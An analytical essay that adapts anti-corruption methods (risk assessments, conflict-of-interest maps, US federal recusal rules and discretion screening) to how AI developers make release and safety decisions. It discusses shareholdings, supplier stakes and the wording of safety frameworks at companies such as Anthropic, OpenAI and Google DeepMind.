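*Corruption risk assessments* (Poltoratskaia and Fazekas, 2023) compares how public bodies in different countries run these assessments. The paper, from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, distinguishes three approaches: centralised, in which an outside body does the analysis; decentralised, in which the organisation assesses itself; and transparency-oriented, in which someone publishes data for anyone to examine.

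Lithuania uses the centralised approach. Its Special Investigations Service has eight officers for this work, and each completes three or four assessments a year. An officer asks a public body for its rules, then for documents its staff have produced, such as signed contracts, and looks for discrepancies between the two. The officer often relies on their own judgment to decide whether a discrepancy counts as a corruption risk. The service publishes its reports. The assessed body has three months to say how it will respond and twelve months to report what it has done. If it leaves a critical risk untreated, the service includes the case in a national anti-corruption plan, which exposes the body to public attention.

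At an AI developer, an outside inspector would read the safety framework and then ask for the test reports, approvals and minutes behind particular releases. The inspector would need a legal right to those documents or a contract that guarantees access. Even state agencies can struggle to get documents, and one official told Poltoratskaia and Fazekas that obtaining them from ministries sometimes took a lot of time and effort.

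The Netherlands took the decentralised approach until 2016 with a system called SAINT. Up to 15 employees spent about a day with two moderators from the National Integrity Office. They listed their organisation's main processes, picked out the riskiest and discussed how well existing measures worked, giving some of their answers anonymously. The moderators told them not to talk about individuals. Management received a confidential report within a week or two. Organisations paid roughly €2,000 to €2,500, on top of a state subsidy. Nobody checked whether managers followed the advice, so there is no way to tell how well the system worked.

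A developer could run a day like this without waiting for a law. Its staff also know better than any inspector where someone could improperly influence a decision. However, employees may say what they think top management wants to hear, especially if top management is part of the problem. Confidentiality encourages employees to speak frankly but leaves outsiders with nothing to check. A developer could reduce this problem by sending the full report to its oversight body and publishing a summary.

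Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, publishes a dashboard of risk indicators for each province, covering crime, education, the share of public tenders that were not open to all bidders, and other matters. The indicators show where corruption is more likely, but they don't identify corrupt officials. ANAC also checks the documents of some very large tenders while the tenders are under way, usually within a few days. It calculates that these checks save 10–20% in health procurement, or more than €900 million a year. Checks of this kind may be the most useful example for decisions about releasing an AI system, because the reviewer can object before the launch.

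Mexico set up a similar combination in 2016. It runs a public platform with officials' asset declarations, sanctions and data on government contracts, and a committee of five citizens monitors the wider system. The committee can make recommendations but can't open investigations, and the system has no standard way to collect data. After a change of president, the system lost political support and much of its funding. A developer's internal assessors could lose their budget in the same way if management controls it.

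Under the transparency-oriented approach, outsiders score a company from its public documents. The AI Safety Index already does something close to this for AI developers.

### Two precedents for private companies

In Kenya, both companies and public bodies must have anti-bribery procedures that suit their size and operations. The draft *Guideline for Corruption Risk Assessment and Management* (2024) from the Ethics and Anti-Corruption Commission (EACC) explains that this duty comes from the Anti-Bribery Act of 2016, and that regulations from 2022 made risk assessment one of the four principles the procedures must follow. Global Compact Network Kenya (2025), a business network, reports that it and the commission launched the finished guidelines for public and private entities in May 2025.

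The finished guide has twelve steps. The chief executive appoints a team, which maps the organisation's functions and asks what could go wrong in each, why, how and with what consequences. Many of the guide's sample risks come from public services, such as school admissions, hospital referrals and the allocation of government housing. Public bodies also face closer supervision. EACC's *Performance Contract for 2026 2027 Financial Year. 23rd Cycle Corruption Prevention Guidelines* (2026) tells them to submit their anti-bribery procedures to the commission and to assess both their core mandate and their support services.

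Kenya requires companies to assess corruption risks, but its law is mainly about bribery. An AI developer could examine its purchasing department thoroughly and never look at its release decisions. However, the guide tells organisations to consider their core functions, which for a developer would presumably include training and releasing models.

Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, has scored companies from the outside on a large scale. Its Defence Companies Index covers 134 of the world's largest arms companies, based in 38 countries. The 56 questions fall into ten areas, including internal controls, conflicts of interest and the use of agents. According to Transparency International Defence & Security's *Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency 2020* (2021), assessors give 2 points for meeting a standard, 1 for partly meeting it and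 0 for no adequate public evidence. They skip questions that don't apply and convert the total to a score out of 100.

The assessors used only what companies published themselves. Each company had four weeks to comment on a draft and could improve its score by publishing more. Linney (2021), in *Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency 2020*, reports that 44% of companies gave feedback. The results were poor:

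| Band | Score | Commitment to anti-corruption and transparency | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 83.3–100 | Very high | 2 |
| B | 66.7–83.2 | High | 14 |
| C | 50.0–66.6 | Moderate | 21 |
| D | 33.3–49.9 | Limited | 23 |
| E | 16.7–33.2 | Low | 31 |
| F | 0–16.6 | Very low | 43 |

36% of the companies published evidence that they assess corruption risks every year and use the results to update their programmes. Three-quarters published nothing about how they reward employees for ethical behaviour. Size doesn't seem to explain the differences, since the 16 companies in the top two bands had defence revenues from $461 million to $57 billion.

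Transparency International Defence & Security's *Arms industry must do more to improve quality and transparency* states that the index does not measure corruption or how well a company's measures work in practice, and that companies with robust measures can still have incidents of corruption. A company with well-written policies that everyone ignores may score well. To encourage openness, the 2020 edition stopped accepting internal documents, so a company that keeps good controls private will score badly.

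An index like this would be quick to build for AI developers because it needs nobody's permission. It could show whether a company publishes rules on who may approve a release, but not whether the company follows them.

### How far the guides agree and whether assessments work

Published guides agree on the general idea but differ on much of the detail. *Looking for consistency in corruption risk assessment* (Petkov, 2018) compared five of them, including a draft of UNODC's, for which Petkov worked as a consultant. One guide had two steps, another three, another five and UNODC's draft six, while the Council of Europe's had none. UNODC's published version shows seven steps in its main diagram and groups them into five in its text.

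The five guides differ in what they tell assessors to look for, which matters more than the number of steps. Only one, from an anti-corruption body in south-east Europe, defines "corruption risk". The Council of Europe's guide also uses the assessment to measure how much corruption is already happening, which the others treat as a separate task. The guides agree more on how to gather information, mostly through interviews, focus groups and documents, and three of them recommend rating likelihood and impact. Two assessors using different guides could therefore collect much the same material about an AI developer but produce risk registers that are hard to compare. Anyone who wants to compare developers would first have to set common definitions and rating scales.

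Petkov argues that assessing a single organisation works better than assessing a whole sector or country, because a particular hospital can't learn what to fix from a finding like "procurement in healthcare is risky". This is plausible, but Petkov also says there is too little evidence to compare the results of different guides.

There is little evidence that corruption risk assessment reduces corruption. U4's *What works in anti-corruption* reviewed research from 2021 to 2025 and found 55 studies that tested whether some measure reduces corruption. Of these, 20 found a significant effect, 29 found one only under certain conditions, 3 found no significant effect and 3 found that the measure made things worse. The review also looked for studies of risk assessment and found none that met its criteria, though it may have missed some because its search favoured well-cited journals and prominent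 organisations. There is better evidence for audits, including from field experiments.

The effect of risk assessments is hard to measure because corruption is hidden, its decline can take years, and many other things change in the meantime. The lack of studies is therefore not evidence that the assessments fail. Poltoratskaia and Fazekas also report that conclusive evidence is lacking, partly because what happens after an assessment is rarely monitored. Lithuania does monitor this, and officials there say that assessed bodies fully carry out about half of the recommendations and are working on another 30%. This shows that public bodies respond to the assessments, but not that their staff take fewer bribes. Perceptions of corruption in Lithuania have improved greatly since the investigating service began, but the assessments are only one possible cause.

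Research by Transparency International UK in 2021, which the U4 review cites, found that almost no business had invested in measuring whether its anti-corruption work was effective. An AI developer could do better by choosing indicators before its first assessment. For example, it could count how often managers override a safety reviewer or change a threshold after seeing test results, then compare the numbers a year later. A fall in overrides could also mean that reviewers had stopped objecting, so someone would have to read the cases as well as count them.

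## Conflicts of interest among the people who decide

A conflict-of-interest map records who would gain from each outcome of a decision, which helps assessors look for ways that someone could distort it. The OECD's (2003) guidelines for its member governments define a conflict of interest as a conflict between an official's public duty and private interests that "could improperly influence the performance of their official duties".

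An actual conflict exists when someone already has both a duty and an interest that could influence how they carry it out. A safety lead who owns company shares and must recommend whether to launch a model has an actual conflict. A potential conflict would become actual if the person took on a relevant duty. An engineer who owns the same shares but works on billing has a potential conflict, because the company might move the engineer to the safety team. A conflict is only apparent if it looks as though an interest could influence someone's work when it couldn't. For example, newspapers might report that a director owns part of a chip supplier when the director sold the stake a year ago.

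A conflict of interest can be "actual" without having changed a decision. Once it has changed one, the OECD prefers to call it misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

Private interests also include family ties, outside roles and negotiations over a future job. Some private interests could make a decision too cautious. For example, a safety team whose budget grows when test results look alarming has an interest in alarming results, and a fair map of conflicts would include that interest.

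### Drawing the map

An assessor starts with one decision, such as whether to release a model, and lists everyone who can shape it. The list should include the people who choose the tests and write up the results as well as those who sign the approval. The assessor writes down each person's duty and then asks about their interests, such as shares, bonuses, debts, outside investments, relatives' jobs and offers from other employers. For each interest, the assessor asks whether the decision could change its value. If it could, the company chooses a remedy. Part of a map for an invented developer might look like this:

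| Person | Duty | Private interest | Could the decision affect it? | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety lead | Recommends release or delay | $20 million in company shares | Yes, a delay could lower the share price | Advises but does not vote |
| Test engineer | Reports the results | Bonus if the model launches this quarter | Yes | Fixed pay instead of the bonus |
| Director | Can halt the release | Stake in a start-up that will build on the model | Yes, if the start-up needs the new model | Sells the stake or abstains |
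| Outside adviser | Reviews the evidence of safety | Is negotiating a job at the developer | Yes, an unwelcome review could cost the adviser the job | Another adviser takes over |
| Security chief | Certifies that the model is hard to steal | Spouse works for the company's landlord | No | A note on file |

The OECD lists several remedies for a conflict of interest. The person can sell the interest, step aside from the decision (recusal), move to another post, or resign from either the outside role or the official one. The organisation can also limit the information they see or rearrange their duties. Declaring an interest does not by itself resolve the conflict, but it lets someone else choose a remedy.

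Recusal works best for conflicts that rarely recur. A safety lead who owns shares in the company has the same conflict at every launch, so recusal each time would leave the lead with little of the job to do. The OECD recommends reassigning duties in such cases.

Another option is a blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages someone's assets without telling them what the trust holds. If a safety lead puts only company shares into the trust, the lead will know what it holds until the trustee sells them. A blind trust therefore helps only if the trustee soon replaces the shares with other investments.

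### The US federal rule

The OECD suggests that managers ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would think the organisation's integrity was at risk. US federal law is stricter. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute, executive branch employees may not participate "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances. The ban covers advice, recommendations and investigations as well as decisions (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*).

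The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains how to apply the statute. The statute applies only if the matter focuses on particular people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. The employee's role in the matter must also be significant. A personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire, because that role is too minor.

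Finally, the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, which requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any size.

Employees must count the interests of a spouse, a minor child or a general partner as their own. They must also count the interests of any organisation they serve as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of anyone with whom they are negotiating a job.

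Most of this would carry over to an AI developer. A decision to release a model concerns one particular company. A tester who writes the report on biological weapons plays a significant part in that decision, even though executives make it, while the recruiter who hired the tester does not. Direct effects are harder to define. Delaying a launch could affect the share price fairly directly, but classing one test as inconclusive could affect it only if the result could have delayed the launch.

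The regulations exempt small holdings. An employee may work on a matter if the employee, spouse and minor children together own no more than $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies the matter affects, so a couple with $8,000 each is over the limit. If an employee's stock rises to $17,500 while they are supervising a contract, they must step aside, get a waiver or sell the excess. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000, and none of the notices the office published between February 2023 and March 2026 changes it.

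### A safety lead with $20 million in shares

Suppose a safety lead holds $20 million in shares of a listed AI developer and must recommend either launching a model now or testing it for three more months. The lead expects the delay to lower the share price by 2%. The delay would then cost the lead:

$20,000,000 × 0.02 = $400,000

The federal exemption limit of $15,000 applies to the value of the whole holding, not to the potential loss. The lead's $20 million holding is about 1,333 times that limit. Someone with the largest exempt holding would lose only $300 from the delay that would cost the lead $400,000.

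The exemption covers only publicly traded securities, so it does not apply to shares in an unlisted company, however small the holding. No holder of Anthropic shares could have qualified before the company listed them in November 2026.

A federal employee who evaluates bids for computer maintenance may hold no more than $15,000 of shares in the bidders. Few people would apply the same limit to a technology company, which pays staff in shares partly to make them care how the company does, even though much more could depend on a safety lead's recommendation than on a maintenance contract.

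The 2% is an assumption. A real delay might cost shareholders nothing, or even raise the share price if investors feared an accident. An assessor should ask for the lead's own estimate before the test results arrive, though it does not need to be exact.

### Directors and founders with outside interests

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) call the unusual governance structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "conflict-laden". They ask whether companies that build a public purpose into their governance risk neglecting ordinary good practice. Investors in a typical start-up ask for board seats, which give them influence over executive appointments, pay and budgets. The interests of the directors who fill those seats are well known, but other directors' interests may be less obvious.

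Some directors have stakes in a developer's customers. After OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman in November 2023, its initial new board of three included Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, and Bret Taylor, who had recently co-founded Sierra. Quora's Poe app offers models from OpenAI and its rivals, and Sierra builds customer-service agents on such models. Both companies could gain from an earlier release of a better model, although Poe could also lose users to OpenAI's own products. An assessor would record these interests without suggesting that either director acted on them.

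Founders often invest in many other companies. WIRED reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to spend $51 million on chips from Rain, a start-up in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had personally invested more than $1 million. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Altman had followed the company's policies and been transparent about his investments. An interest like this mainly bears on purchasing decisions. It would affect a safety decision only if the two were linked, for example if delaying a model meant OpenAI needed fewer chips.

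Fan and Nguyen also examine Elon Musk's conflicts of interest at xAI. In June 2024, Tesla shareholders sued Musk, alleging that he had diverted talent and resources from Tesla to xAI. Musk had responded to reports that Nvidia chips meant for Tesla had gone to his other companies by saying that Tesla had nowhere to install them. For safety decisions, an assessor would ask whether someone who runs several companies could rush a model at one of them for use by another. Tesla, for instance, offers xAI's Grok in its cars.

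### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Some developers also back start-ups that build on their models. Anthropic has a fund with the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. OpenAI announced its Startup Fund in 2021, with money from Microsoft and other outside investors, and promised the start-ups early access to its new systems.

In February 2024, Axios reported that Sam Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, that it had always intended this to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. A securities filing in late March showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, alleged that he had never told the board he owned the fund while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial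 interest in the company.

OpenAI's reply is about whether Altman could profit from the fund, while Toner's allegation is about what the board knew. Both could be true, and the public evidence does not establish what Altman told the board.

The federal rule suggests that a conflict of interest can exist without personal profit. A federal employee who serves as a fund's general partner must count the fund's interests as their own, even if they have not invested in it. By that standard, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, Altman would probably have had a conflict in any decision that directly affected the fund's start-ups, including some decisions about when to release a model.

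The OECD recommends that organisations formally document declared interests and how they dealt with them. If OpenAI's board had recorded the arrangement in its minutes in 2021, a dispute over what the board knew would have been easy to resolve.

### Suppliers that own shares

Listed US companies must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which directors, executive officers, their close relatives or large voting shareholders have a material interest. These disclosures help an assessor but leave out many of the people who shape safety decisions. A safety lead who is not an executive officer would not normally appear, even with $20 million in shares. Someone who holds only non-voting shares may not appear either.

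Some of Anthropic's shareholders also sell to it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it listed its shares, describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly "strategic business partners". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon and Google, which both hold Class N shares, would own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing. Seven companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

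Broadcom supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and could become its lender. It bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes instead of paying cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach.

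Google's funding of Anthropic could matter more for safety decisions. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets. After Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, another $10 billion remained available, subject to conditions. If a safety delay would cause Anthropic to miss a revenue target and lose access to some of this money, the whole company would have an interest in launching on time, and no single executive could remove the conflict by stepping aside.

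Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public documents, so outsiders can't check whether meeting any of them depended on a particular launch date. Zinner also points out that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. An internal assessor could ask to see the targets and check whether the people who negotiate with suppliers also help decide on launches. A developer could also ask its funders to extend a deadline whenever its board delays a model for safety reasons.

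A company that supplies an AI developer can also compete with it and own part of it. If delaying one of Google's own models shifted $1 billion of profit to Anthropic, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would entitle it to about $134 million of that. This gives Google a small reason to worry less about the delay.

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through xAI, also rents computing capacity to it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, on the blog capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If the industry discussed a joint slowdown, SpaceX would have to consider the effect on both its own models and the rent it receives from Anthropic.

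The same pattern exists at OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm, which had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Votes without money and money without votes

Anthropic's structure separates voting power from financial interest, so a map of it needs a column for each:

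| Holder | Power | Financial interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Google | No vote on general matters | Large shareholdings |
| Founders' special share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | None from this share |
| Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect the other four directors | None, by design |
| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Their shares |

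Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", but this does not necessarily apply to the directors they choose. An assessor would have to check each director's holdings separately.

The founders own other shares that do rise and fall in value. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If a founder with $1 billion in shares honours the pledge, a 2% fall costs the founder $4 million and the recipients $16 million, and the founder may also care a great deal about the recipients.

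### Evidence from drug advisers

Some of the best evidence on whether people with conflicts of interest decide differently comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs, and many of these experts have worked for drug companies.

A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of participants stepped aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most of the meetings with votes that the researchers could analyse, but it would not have changed the outcome at any of them.

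In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes by nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members typically had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for members with financial ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

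These studies can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a drug company may hire experts who already like its products. The percentages also don't carry over to AI developers, whose staff have far larger stakes and do different work. But a developer's employees most resemble the experts with ties to one company. An outside expert who advises several rival developers may be safer than one who depends on a single client.

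### When disclosure makes advice worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure of conflicts of interest in an experiment published in 2005. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had a closer look, suggested values to them. Advisers who earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the volunteers didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 if they did.

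Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough. They ended up with less money than when the conflict was secret, and the advisers ended up with more. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or they may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people trusted advisers less when the advisers disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow their advice, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

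Some evidence also supports disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, mandatory disclosure led more of them to decline. A tester might turn down an optional launch bonus if the board would learn who had accepted one.

An experiment with a coin jar is very different from a decision about an AI model, and a board may be better at discounting advice than volunteers who have just met their adviser. It would still be unwise for a safety lead who owns $20 million in shares to mention them at the start of a meeting and then carry on as usual. It would be better for someone else to tell the directors beforehand, and for the directors to vote after the lead has left the room.

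### When everyone who understands the model owns shares

Recusal requires someone else who can decide. Suppose forty people at a developer understand a model's dangerous capabilities well, and all of them own shares in the company. If all forty step aside, the decision falls to people who may not understand the evidence. A committee with no conflicts but little knowledge could make a worse decision than an expert with $20 million at stake.

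Federal law partly addresses conflicts among expert advisers by letting officials grant an advisory committee member a waiver if they certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The committee keeps the expert, and there is a record of who decided the expert was worth the risk. A developer could do the same, but if it issued forty identical waivers at every launch, they would soon become a formality.

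Some people would say that no remedy is needed, because shareholders also lose money if a model causes a disaster. This is true, but the incentive is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a disaster would make the safety lead's $20 million in shares worthless. The delay costs the lead $400,000, so it pays off financially only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points:

$400,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 2%

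If the delay reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it would save the lead an expected $200,000 but cost them $400,000, so launching immediately would be the better financial choice for them. Yet if the disaster would do $100 billion of harm to other people, the delay would spare those people an expected loss of $1 billion. The lead's shares can't fall below zero, so they reflect very little of this harm, and none of it if nobody traces it back to the model.

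Shareholders can also sell before the disaster. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Executives at both banks lost a great deal on their remaining shares, but the study found that between 2000 and 2008 the top five at Bear Stearns had taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion. Large shareholdings did not prevent either collapse, although we can't observe the disasters they have prevented elsewhere.

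Delayed vesting addresses this problem by making staff wait years before they own or can sell their shares. If the safety lead can't sell for five years, a fall in price that lasts six months costs the lead nothing. But delaying a launch still costs the lead money if rivals win customers permanently, and vesting does little to change the lead's calculation about a disaster. Delayed vesting is most useful against someone who hopes to sell soon after a launch. A developer could also reserve the right to take back shares from anyone who hid a test result.

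A developer can make pay depend less on launches by ending bonuses for shipping a model on time. This is easy to do, and there is little reason for anyone who tests models to receive such bonuses. Replacing shares is harder. A developer could pay its few final decision-makers in cash or in a diversified fund, but they may already own shares from earlier years, and selling those could mean a large tax bill. Federal employees whom the government directs to sell can sometimes defer the tax, but company staff presumably could not. Insider trading law may also stop people from selling while they know about an unpublished test result.

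A safety lead who owned no equity would still work with colleagues who do. If 3,000 colleagues held an average of $2 million each, a decision by the lead that lowered the equity's value by 2% would cost them $120 million in total, and they might resent the lead for some time.

The most promising option is to separate the people who explain the evidence from the people who vote on it. Staff who hold shares could run the tests, present the results and answer questions, and a small panel with a majority of outside members could then decide. Only the panel would need strict limits on its holdings, so the company could keep paying almost everyone else in shares.

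The panel would still depend on what staff chose to tell it. One safeguard would be to let members read raw test results and question any tester in private. Suitable outsiders may also have stakes in rival developers, which could give them a reason to hold a model back. Federal rules allow an FDA committee member to review a new drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the maker of its only competitor, because the limit for companies that are affected but not directly involved is $25,000.

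Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. The committee would help only if its members had no large stake in its decisions, and directors appointed by investors would usually have one. Paying outside members in shares would give them the same conflict, and auditors who depend on a developer's fees also have a conflict of interest.

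Outside members also need votes that insiders can't easily override. Anthropic expects its trustees to have no financial interest, but Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing founders and employees who own shares to overrule the trust together.

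## Discretion in safety frameworks

Even a decision-maker who owns no shares in a developer has to apply the developer's own rules, which leave a great deal to choice. A discretion point is a place in a rule where a named person or group may choose among outcomes. Klitgaard's formula includes discretion as one component of corruption but doesn't specify how much is too much.

### Confining, structuring and checking

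The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis took up this problem in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), a book about police officers, prosecutors, parole boards and other officials whose choices courts rarely review. Davis wrote that officials have discretion whenever the limits on their power leave them free to choose "among possible courses of action or inaction". Inaction matters because it often leaves no record. A police officer who lets a driver off may write nothing down, and a developer that decides not to run a test may also leave no record of that decision.

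Davis wanted to remove unnecessary discretion and control the rest, since no rule can cover every case. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits. Structuring it means governing how the official chooses within those limits, for example by requiring written reasons. Checking it means having someone else review the choice. In the ambulance purchase, a 5% limit on price rises confines the contract manager's discretion, a duty to explain each rise structures it, and the need for the finance director's signature checks it.

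Davis also recommended "open precedents", which let people see whether officials treat similar cases alike. A developer could do this by publishing how it resolved each borderline test result.

### How governments screen draft laws

Some governments check draft laws for excessive discretion. South Korea began screening drafts for corruption risk in 2006. Lithuania's Special Investigations Service and Moldova's National Anticorruption Centre also review drafts. Their checklists differ, but common warning signs include vague criteria, missing deadlines, unlimited exceptions and one official holding several powers, such as both writing and enforcing a rule.

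A law might read, "An inspector may close a restaurant within a reasonable time if its hygiene is unsatisfactory, except in special cases." A reviewer would object to "may", "reasonable", "unsatisfactory" and "special cases". Even without knowing anything about the inspectors, the reviewer can see that the clause would let a dishonest one threaten a clean restaurant and spare a filthy one.

The same warning signs suggest questions for a safety framework:

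| Warning sign in a draft law | Question for a safety framework |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody in particular holds the power | Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold? |
| Vague criteria | On what evidence? |
| Missing deadline | By when, and what happens if nobody decides? |
| Unlimited exceptions | Who may grant an exception, and for how long? |
| One person with several powers | Can the people who apply the rule also rewrite it? |
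| No duty to give reasons | Who writes the reasons down, and who reads them? |

### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process, and these four areas carry equal weight. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it partially addresses, and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

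| Company | Overall | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best provision found on each criterion | 54% | 75% |

The last row gives the score of a hypothetical company that copied, for each criterion, the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted. It would score three times the median.

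Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Most frameworks are much less clear about what decision they require. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that such language limits what a regulator can verify. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately", but the August version reads "we may notify". A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to notify, but a company that said only that it "may" do so breaks no promise by staying silent. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "may", though the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge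 that detailed commitments create legal exposure, but argue that this exposure is the kind of accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

Like the index of defence companies, the study scores published wording rather than practice. It scores Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also assesses things other than the framework. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The study discloses this, but an integrity assessor would have asked someone else to score that framework. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

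### The frameworks clause by clause

Anthropic is clear about who decides, but one of the two decision-makers, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also has several other powers. The officer proposes changes to the policy, oversees how staff carry it out, receives reports of breaches and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A reviewer of draft laws would flag this combination of powers. Anthropic limits it by requiring the board to approve changes and allowing staff to report a breach to someone else.

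Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils involved in governance. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers instead to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell whom to ask about a decision.

On evidence, Google DeepMind's earlier version described one threshold for automated AI research as substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. Anthropic does give one. If normal progress multiplies a measure of training scale and efficiency by 9 in a year, the threshold is two years' worth of progress in one:

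9 × 9 = 81

It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research, and two honest people who agree on the figure of 81 could still disagree about its cause.

A deadline can be weaker than it looks if the company controls when it starts. Anthropic's policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, starting when the company determines that the model is riskier. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so a team could study the question for three months without being late.

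OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a better example, the company's monitoring rules. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert during training or testing, staff from the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff still use judgement, but the deadline and the default of pausing limit it.

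Exceptions to safety commitments get less attention. Anthropic says it will keep to the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report or else "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report, which comes out every three to six months. The clause does not name anyone who must approve a deviation beforehand. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. A company may need to act quickly, but it could at least list the circumstances in which exceptions are allowed and require a review afterwards.

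Anthropic promises to explain publicly whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and to list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The list is unusually useful because a later reader can check whether any of those conditions has occurred. It would be more useful if OpenAI had to give the document to someone outside management.

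### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI fixes in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The final decision, however, reflects the "holistic judgment" quoted earlier. An assessor might suggest this wording instead:

> The head of safety testing decides in writing, within ten working days of the last planned test, whether the model has reached the threshold. A model that exceeds the preset score on any test counts as having reached the threshold, unless the head explains why that test is misleading and a reviewer from outside the product teams agrees. If nobody decides in time, the model counts as having reached it. The board committee receives the decision, the reasons and any dissent before launch.

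The head can still set aside the result of a bad test. But if a model exceeds the threshold on two of five tests, the head has to explain why both results should be set aside and persuade someone else. Under the original wording, the head would only have to find the evidence as a whole unconvincing. An auditor could count how many results the head set aside in a year and compare the dates.

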